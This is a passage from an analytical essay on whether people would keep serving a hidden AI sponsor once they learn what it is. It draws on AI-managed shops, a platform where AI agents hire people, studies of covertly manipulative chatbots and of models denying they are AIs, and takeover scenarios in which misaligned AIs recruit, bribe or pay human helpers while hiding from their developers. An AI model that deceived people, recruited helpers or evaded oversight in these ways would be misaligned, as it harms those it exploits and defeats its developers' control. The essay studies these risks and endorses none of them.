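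Luna also had less freedom than the publicity suggested. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise notes that the operations team still approved significant purchases. The company also intervened in staffing. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, said Luna could fire people but "wouldn't do it lightly", and would first work with anyone whose performance slipped.

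In August 2026 Andon Labs reported the first dismissal of a worker managed by Luna. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

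OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) states that the AI fired the worker, but that entry is an automatically generated summary. The more detailed account in The Next Web is better evidence. According to that account, the human sponsor had the final say over who worked at the store.

The worker may have kept arriving late simply because lateness had no consequences. It doesn't necessarily show contempt for an AI boss, or the kind of holding back that Marta might try if she stayed with Paul unwillingly. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner. Luna watched the shop through cameras and managed it by email and telephone, so it had some of the same trouble as the Iranian handlers who paid for footage of the wrong place.

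Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" on a shelf that customers could see. They knew an AI was giving the orders and thought some were ridiculous, but they stayed at work. Evidently people can keep working for an AI manager they neither admire nor feel attached to, provided the job is otherwise tolerable.

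### Half a million people for hire

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, report that within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. The site advertised its purpose, so these workers were not deceived recruits, but their registrations show that many people are willing, at least in principle, to take orders from an AI.

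But registering takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything. On 20 February the researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks, or "bounties", which together offered 12,049 places. Requesters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but only two of those showed any filled places. The paper gives conflicting figures for filled places across all the bounties, with 295 in one passage and a rate of 0.8 per cent in another, which would be about 100. Even the higher figure is less than 2.5 per cent of the places offered, and amounts to about one filled place for every 1,800 registered workers.

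This shortfall seems to have arisen mostly because requesters failed to hire, not because too few workers applied. The typical bounty attracted 29 applications, and the paper gives two totals for all applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000, both well above the number of places.

Some people probably also worked without appearing in the figures. One of the researchers applied for a bounty that required following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that other requesters also collect work at the application stage without paying for it. If so, the site's records understate how much people did for strangers. The records are also little help in judging how long people would keep doing it, since most never got a second task.

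Workers could not tell which bounties came from an AI. Of the 303 bounties, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels meant for software, but people and programs can use both. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 cases, including bounties that had clearly come from automated accounts. One of those accounts posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart.

So a worker who expected an AI might be serving a person without ever finding out. On a site like this, a fraudster could pose as a harmless AI assistant, using the AI as the false flag. People who have agreed to work for "an AI" don't necessarily know who the sponsor is.

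About 4.8 per cent of views of bounties from the software channels led to an application, against 5.5 per cent for bounties from the website. The gap should have been larger if workers disliked AI requesters and could recognise them. But the labels were useless, so the small gap is weak evidence of indifference, although display names such as "Claude" and "Cursor Agent" gave some workers a hint. A poster called "Bubo Dangerson" gave a much stronger hint, offering $90 for a 3D modeller to design a robot shell and explaining, "I need a body." That bounty got 31 applications, almost exactly the typical number.

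Dubious work did not especially put applicants off either. A bounty for creating Gmail and Google Voice accounts drew 87 applications. A posting for someone to impersonate another person at job interviews and in daily meetings drew 72. Another, for help with the one-time codes that protect accounts, drew 79. Like the people who answered advertisements on Telegram, the applicants had little idea who would benefit. But applying takes little effort, and the figures don't show how many would have gone through with the task.

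Other tasks would have looked innocent. An automated system called GroundAssist posted seven bounties that had workers telephone a public library and report what they learned to a web address, where software collected the answers. A worker could complete that job without wondering whether a person would read the result. People who do short, isolated tasks may never discover that they are working for an AI, and so may never have to decide how to respond.

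### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a partner once they know it is a machine, even if it behaves just as a human partner would. Researchers call this the machine penalty and usually measure it with simple games played for money.

In the most common game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. For example, each might get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperating can earn a player more than refusing, as long as each expects the other to return it.

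In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game with either a person or a bot. They told some players the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bot was better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when players knew it was a bot. Their bias against it persisted throughout the game, even though it kept behaving cooperatively.

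The experiment tests whether people mind that their partner is an AI. No AI gave orders, and the bot had no hidden aim beyond doing well in the game. More importantly for Marta, the players were told what their partner was before the first round. Their reluctance is like that of an American official who turns down a Soviet diplomat at the start, and it explains why an AI handler might want to pass as a person. The experiment doesn't show what players would do if they learned the truth after cooperating with a supposed human for many rounds.

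The penalty is also easier to reduce than the 2019 result might suggest. In a 2026 experiment, a single exchange of messages raised cooperation with an AI from 49 to 84 per cent. Marta and Paul will have exchanged hundreds of messages by the time she finds out what he is. If talking has a similar effect outside the laboratory, an AI handler's chances of keeping her could be much better than the penalty measured between silent strangers suggests. But Paul would also have used those messages to deceive her, and people in a short game for small stakes have no such grievance.

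### A week of texting

The gangs behind romance-baiting scams win a victim's affection over weeks of text messages and then persuade him to put his savings into a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the early part of this work. They told 22 participants that they would each text with two people for seven days. One was a human operator, and the other was a model set up to imitate the way people text.

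The participants trusted the model more than the human, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. They complied with 46 per cent of the model's requests and 18 per cent of the human's. If each participant received one request from each partner, about ten people complied with the model and about four with the human, so the gap would have changed considerably if a few people had decided differently.

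The participants believed that both partners were human, so the machine penalty could not apply. The compliance figures therefore show what an AI can achieve before discovery, not how many people would have complied after it. They do make it plausible that an AI handler could build the sort of attachment that kept some of the West German secretaries working.

That attachment might be unusually fragile, though. Several of the secretaries forgave a lover for hiding whom he worked for because they still believed he loved them. Someone who learns that her partner is a chatbot has reason to doubt the affection at once. But scam victims already become attached to somebody who doesn't exist, often a character whom several operators take turns writing. A victim who longs for that character to be real may find ways to keep believing in it.

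Gressel and colleagues also asked commercial models outright whether they were AIs. Models from all the major vendors impersonated people and denied being AIs, even when the researchers explicitly prompted them to disclose it. An applicant to Andon Market who asked Luna would apparently have got an honest answer, but a recruit who asks a hostile sponsor's chatbot may not. If it lies to her, she would be no more wilfully blind than Frank Kermode was when he asked about the CIA and was lied to.

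### Advice with a hidden aim

The most detailed figures on how people react to a reveal come from an experiment in which everyone knew from the start that they were talking to an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online and analysed the responses of 488 of them. Participants first rated their agreement with a series of statements, then picked a topic, such as managing money or trusting companies with data, and asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer the conversation towards a harmful aim related to the topic, such as encouraging risky decisions about money.

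Participants had to send between seven and ten messages. For 250 of them, the chat looked ordinary. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies, and participants could click on one to see which phrase was manipulative and what hidden aim it might serve.

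The warning protected people well. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without it moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was pushing, while those with it moved 3.3 points. Warned participants also thought much less of the chatbot. When asked whether it had good intentions, they gave an average rating of 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.02 in the unwarned group.

Then came the reveal. The researchers told everyone that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate, and what its hidden aim had been. Participants immediately rated the advice again on the same seven-point scales:

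| Rating of the advice | Unwarned, before reveal | Unwarned, after reveal | Warned, before reveal | Warned, after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Learning that the adviser had been working against them made people less inclined, on average, to follow its advice, though some inclination remained. The reveal was news to the unwarned group, and their average intention to act fell by 0.61 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. The warned group had less to learn, and their average fell by 0.42. The unwarned group changed their opinion of the advice more than their plans, lowering their rating of its accuracy by 0.98 points.

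This is less alarming than it may sound, because the question was whether people planned to act on "at least some" of the advice. A chatbot that pushes risky investments may also recommend making a budget, so a participant could reject everything that served the hidden aim and still sincerely give a high answer. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the unwarned group, individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, twice the size of the average fall, so some participants probably abandoned the advice altogether while others didn't change their minds at all. No one checked what participants did afterwards.

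The order in which people learned things seems to have mattered. Even after learning the full truth, the unwarned group was more inclined to act (3.63) than the warned group had been before learning it (3.23). People who have decided to follow advice may stay partly committed to it, as the customers of a low-balling car dealer do. But the warned group had also seen the manipulation pointed out phrase by phrase, which is more persuasive than a paragraph at the end. The unwarned participants had also written down their first ratings only minutes earlier, so they may have stayed close to them to appear consistent.

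Smith and colleagues did not ask again, after the reveal, whether this chatbot had good intentions, so nobody knows how far trust in it fell. They did repeat some questions about AI assistants in general. Ratings of how honest such assistants are about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the conversation to 4.52 afterwards in the unwarned group, and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the warned group. Willingness to act on an assistant's advice without checking it was already low, and it fell from 3.29 to 2.99 in the unwarned group and from 3.47 to 3.07 in the warned group.

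The warned group's rating of whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while the unwarned group's barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54. Perhaps the unwarned participants blamed the researchers, who had just admitted to instructing the chatbot, while the warned participants had spent half the conversation watching a chatbot try to trick them. If so, people who learn of a hidden aim may forgive the AI when they can blame a human.

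The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that participants in the warned group sent to the chatbot while it was trying to influence them. In 40.5 per cent, the participant went along without resistance, and in 28.4 per cent argued with the content of the advice. Only 4.6 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives, as when one participant asked whether it was trying to manipulate them.

The first of these figures probably exaggerates how compliant people were after the warning, because it counts whole conversations. Participants sent about eight messages each on average, so roughly a third of the messages must have come before the warning. Participants also had to keep talking to the manipulative chatbot, because they needed to send seven messages to finish the study, which paid about $7. The messages do show that people who know an adviser has a hidden aim more often argue with what it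 says than ask why it says it. Jerry Whitworth was more direct than most of them, since he kept asking who the buyers were.

### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have had people work for a long time, make sacrifices or break the law for an apparently human employer and then told them that an AI was behind it. The experiment with the hidden adviser lasted half an hour, and the texting study lasted a week. The shop staff worked for longer, but they found out at or near the beginning. None of these people had committed a crime that the AI could use against them, and none would have lost much by leaving.

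Part of the reason is that no ethics committee would allow researchers to make volunteers break the law or risk their savings. A study using long, dull work would be much easier to justify. A company could hire people for six weeks of legal online work under a manager they took to be human, and in the fourth week tell a random half of them that the manager was an AI. Everyone could then move to the same work under a human manager for the same pay. Because nobody would lose money by moving, the difference in how many moved from each group would measure how much people minded the AI itself. If 20 per cent of the uninformed workers moved and 30 per cent of the informed ones did, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

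The company could then make moving more expensive, for instance by taking away a bonus, and see how much of the objection remained. It could also vary whether the manager had chatted with the workers or only sent instructions, which would separate the effect of attachment from that of pay. It could not reproduce the fear of prison that made confessing so hard for Whitworth.

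## Whether the human cases predict loyalty to an AI

Until somebody runs an experiment like the six-week one, any forecast of how Marta would treat an AI sponsor has to rest on people who discovered human sponsors. The argument from their cases has four premises:

1. Many deceived recruits continued after discovery.
2. They continued because of particular conditions, namely reframed loyalty, money, compromise and attachment to the recruiter.
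3. A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend, could supply those conditions.
4. Learning that the sponsor is an AI would not outweigh them.

Therefore, some people would keep serving an AI after learning what it was.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a handful of enthusiasts would make it true. If "some" means enough people to affect what the AI can do, the conclusion is more interesting but much harder to defend.

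### What the human cases establish

The first premise holds even if the record over-represents people who continued, because it requires only that many did, not most. Quitters missing from the record also can't account for the student association, where nearly all the presidents up to 1964 carried on.

But those presidents had discovered that they were serving their own government. When the sponsor was an enemy, the evidence comes from scattered individuals, such as Jerry Whitworth, and from Israeli cases that are mostly still in the courts. This evidence shows that people sometimes knowingly continue working for an enemy, but not what percentage do.

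The second premise is harder to test because the conditions usually occur together. John Walker, for example, was both Whitworth's friend and the source of his pay. The premise also risks explaining too much, because a historian who can choose from four conditions, plus fear and excitement, can account for anyone who stayed.

Cases in which one condition changed are more informative. Whitworth wrote to the FBI soon after the Soviets refused to pay him, although Walker was still his friend. Margarete Breitbach, the chancellery secretary, stopped spying within months of her lover's disappearance. The student officers broke with the CIA as their politics moved away from the agency's.

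Other things changed at the same time in each of these cases, so none is a clean experiment. They still support the second premise better than a long list of spies who had both money and lovers. They also suggest that different conditions keep different people loyal, so an AI might not have to supply all four.

### What an AI could supply

Money is the easiest condition for an AI to supply. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that AI agents can pay people, as well as persuade and deceive them as chatbots can. But an AI misusing its developers' or users' money would have to keep them from noticing, and a recruit who stayed only for the pay would leave when it ran out.

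An AI could also keep an exact record of everything a recruit had done. But exposing him would carry an extra risk for the AI, because he might lead its developers to it, and they could switch it off or retrain it. A recruit who thought this through might decide, as Whitworth did, that the threat to expose him was a bluff.

A recruit who discovered that his sponsor was an AI would be less sure of his reasoning than Whitworth was, because he would know less about what the sponsor cared about. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argues that an AI might care little about losing an individual copy of itself. Developers constantly create and destroy copies during training, so goals that survive training probably don't depend on keeping any one copy alive. A recruit who believed this couldn't count on the AI's fear of being switched off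 to protect him.

An AI handler has one advantage in building attachment because it doesn't have to leave. Elizabeth Bentley's lover died, and the East German service recalled several of its Romeos. An AI could stay in contact for years unless its developers replaced or altered it.

People can also become attached to something they know is software. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. In December 2021 he told Sarai he was an assassin who intended to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow when police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail's plan was his own and he was ill, so his case is weak evidence of whether an ordinary recruit would keep running errands for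 an AI.

Reframed loyalty is the hardest condition for an AI to supply. An AI has no nation, and it can't appeal to having fought on the same side as the recruit's parents in a war. It would need to find people who already believed in a cause it could plausibly claim to serve, as the CIA did with the student presidents.

The AI might instead offer recruits a share in its success. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists several ways AIs might win human allies, including deception, threats and "genuine promises" that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Such a promise could still work after recruits discover whom they serve, when deception about the sponsor no longer works. But a recruit who accepted it would be relying on the AI to win, and would have reason to change sides if it began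 to lose.

He would also have to believe the promise. Shulman says an AI's promises of good treatment might or might not be true, and that people would find it hard to tell. He cites the local groups who joined the Spanish conquistadors against the Aztec empire. They supplied the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew it, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them afterwards. The groups knew their allies were Spaniards, but they misjudged what the Spaniards would do after winning.

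Such distrust matters less when the reward comes quickly. Shulman notes that an AI could offer some benefits that people could check at once. Someone an AI pays every Friday needs to trust it for only a week at a time, so doubts about its distant promises may not stop him working. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for money and plausible for attachment. It is weaker for compromise, and for loyalty it probably holds only among people with unusual views.

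### Learning that it is an AI, and learning what it is doing

The fourth premise fails if people find serving a machine intolerable, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects many would. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR, he imagines an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them. He thinks this could become technically possible, but says, "I don’t think the humans in that scenario would put up with that", and hopes they wouldn't. The machine penalty gives his view some experimental support.

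But many people care little about who pays them. The baristas at Andon Labs' café kept working under an AI manager they mocked, and CIA money at *Encounter* troubled Roy Jenkins no more than money from a distiller would have. Lee's scenario is also much more oppressive than an occasional errand, and people who would refuse to let an AI direct their every movement might still deliver parcels for it.

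A few people might be glad to learn that they had been helping an AI. Shulman expects an AI to be able to ask why it should obey human governments when it had no part in electing them. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra compares AI systems to a population under the near-absolute control of a group that doesn't share its values. She writes that people in that position would not need to be psychopaths to launch an uprising. She intends this as a warning to developers, but a sympathetic reader could take it as a reason to help the AI.

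Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that AIs may well deserve rights, and that he would welcome a compromise that respected them. But he doesn't expect one from AIs that could defeat humanity entirely. He expects that such AIs would, by default, run the world for whatever goals they happen to have, which might place no value on beauty or on preventing suffering. Someone can therefore care a great deal about the welfare of AI systems and still refuse to help one take power.

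Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two discoveries. A recruit may learn that he is working for an AI, or he may learn that the AI is acting against human control. Luna's staff learned that an AI was managing them, but a human company paid their wages and could overrule the AI. A person might dislike such a job because it seems undignified or strange, but he wouldn't be betraying anyone by doing it.

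Now suppose Marta learns that the AI behind Paul is hiding its activities from its developers, who would shut it down if they knew. This is much more like discovering an enemy sponsor. She would probably have refused if she had known, and she has been helping to harm people she never meant to harm. If she continues, she can no longer say she was only doing a job for an unusual employer.

In one respect, a hostile AI could be worse for a recruit than a hostile state. Whitworth could expect to enjoy his money even if the Soviet Union benefited from the codes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in Luisa Rodriguez's summary, expects the default path to lead to an AI takeover and human extinction because AI can pursue its goals better without people, not because it will hate them. If he is right, the AI would eventually have no use for its recruits either.

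This gives a recruit a selfish reason to stop as well as a moral one, but the selfish reason may be weak. Suppose his work raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in ten million. If he values his own life at $10 million, the extra risk costs him $1, which a modest fee easily covers. A recruit who thinks only of himself could therefore understand exactly what he was doing and continue. But across eight billion people, the same increase means 800 expected deaths, which would give a recruit who cared about strangers an overwhelming reason to stop.

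A recruit may never have such clear information. Krook considers one case in which an AI goes beyond a user's lawful instructions and commits a crime, and another in which an anonymous user's intentions are unknown. A recruit at the bottom of the chain might receive the same messages in either case, or if the AI were faithfully obeying a criminal. Karnofsky thinks that even if AIs were plainly seeking autonomy and gathering resources, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous". So a recruit would often suspect, but not know, that an AI was acting against human control, and he could avoid asking, as Elimelech Stern did with his Telegram contact.

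The fourth premise is therefore believable when the recruit learns only that he has been working for an AI. It is much more doubtful when he has good evidence that the AI is acting against human control, unless he is already trapped, sympathises with the AI, or cares very little about anyone else.

### How many helpers would matter

Cotra worries that a small number of human helpers might be enough for misaligned AIs. Writers who expect such AIs to find helpers don't generally claim that most people would help. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone at which a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. Until then, AIs depend on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. In her conversation with Lee, she guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI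 population. If automation cut that number to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become very important in thinking about a takeover.

Lee doubts that the number will fall that far any time soon. Many jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world, and if a vital mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. He thinks an AI-run society that relied on people for physical work would need tens of millions of them. He gives full self-sufficiency less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten.

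Whether a low rate of loyalty would be dangerous depends largely on which of them is right. Suppose 200,000 people unknowingly work for a misaligned AI, 5 per cent discover what it is while they are still free to choose, and 10 per cent of those continue. These invented figures leave 1,000 knowing helpers, which could eventually be a dangerous number on Cotra's assumptions but would be negligible on Lee's. The helpers would also need to be able to do the right work in the right places, although both Cotra and Lee think an AI could eventually direct people without specialised knowledge.

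Shulman expects a capable AI to look for allies among governments and other human factions. He thinks it plausible that factions pursuing their own interests could do much of the work of subjugating humanity. He also says that people resist persuasion considerably and that propaganda is no "magic weapon". Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. Shulman replied that a government might fear that somebody else would accept the AI's offer if it refused.

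Patel conceded that an AI might get help by pretending to be a human criminal group. This false flag would explain how a government or a gang could start helping. The fourth premise requires them to carry on after learning the truth, and the false flag doesn't explain why they would.

An AI that could keep its helpers from learning whom they serve might never need their loyalty. In the earlier *Appendices* on Cold Takes, Cotra mentions that an AI in training might bribe an employee of the company that built it, but she considers acts like this more speculative than subtler ways of exploiting people's biases. Humans would regard bribery as a blatant violation and punish it heavily if they found out, and the AI might usually have easier options. If so, relatively few recruits would ever have to decide whether to help an AI knowingly.

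### Six months of deliveries

Leo, an invented courier, spends one day a week delivering parcels for a client called Nina, whom he knows only through messages. He knows that some of the parcels contain untaxed tobacco. Nina pays him $400 a day, and he could earn $150 elsewhere. He estimates a 1 in 100 chance each week of a $5,000 fine, an expected cost of $50. The deliveries therefore leave him $200 a week better off than working elsewhere.

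After six months, Leo learns that Nina is an AI. He learns nothing else about it, and he has no reason to think its owners would object to what it is doing. Judging by the human cases, he will probably continue, perhaps after asking for more money. He would stop only if avoiding an AI client were worth more than $200 a week to him. The Israeli renovation worker allegedly filmed one more road after tracing a payment to Iran, which should have been a far more disturbing discovery. But Leo can leave more easily than most recruits in the historical cases, because his offence is minor and he has other work.

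If Nina cut his pay to $200, the advantage would disappear, and even a mild dislike of working for an AI would make him quit. He would probably stop answering messages, since he would gain nothing by confessing to the tobacco. Whitworth also resigned once the money stopped.

Suppose the pay stays at $400, but Leo learns that the parcels have contained something that could send a courier to prison for ten years. He now has much more to fear from confessing, though perhaps less than he imagines. Krook expects a hired worker's liability to depend on what he knew, under the principle that someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime is an innocent agent. Learning what is in the parcels therefore affects Leo's liability far more than learning that Nina is an AI. He can still say that he didn't know, but only if he stops before the next delivery.

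Leo may doubt that the police would believe him, since he admits that he knew about the tobacco. Some of Krook's proposed reforms could make this worse. Krook suggests strict liability for workers where the risks are common knowledge, so a court could convict them without proving that they knew of the crime. The rule might discourage people from accepting vague errands from AI agents, but it would also give someone like Leo less reason to come forward, unless the law offered him a safe way out.

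Attachment makes Leo's response harder to predict. Suppose the parcels again contain only tobacco, but Nina has written to him every evening and helped him through a divorce. Unlike the West German secretaries who forgave their lovers, Leo has immediate reason to doubt that the affection was real. He might leave in humiliation, or stay for much less than $400 because the conversations still comfort him. If he stays for Nina, he should lose interest when a different AI takes over the messages at the same pay.

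His politics could matter too. If Leo had argued for years that AI systems deserve legal protection, he might welcome the discovery and carry on for less money, much as the student presidents accepted the CIA. He should then leave if Nina turned out to be doing things he thought were wrong. If he had never thought about AI rights before he found out, he would more likely be making excuses for keeping the $200.

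Even if Leo didn't mind working for an AI, he would probably resist a more serious errand. The cases suggest he would refuse if Nina asked him to help hurt somebody. But he might go on doing the easier job, as several of the Israeli recruits did.

Finally, suppose Leo gets clear proof that Nina is evading its developers and that his parcels are helping it do so. With only $200 a week to lose and a small fine to fear, he should quit, and he might well report what he knows. The three Cubans whom Edwin Wilson hired did both. If Leo has only a strange remark in a message to go on, he could easily ignore it and keep driving. If he had clear proof but was facing ten years in prison, he might detest what Nina was doing and still make the next delivery.
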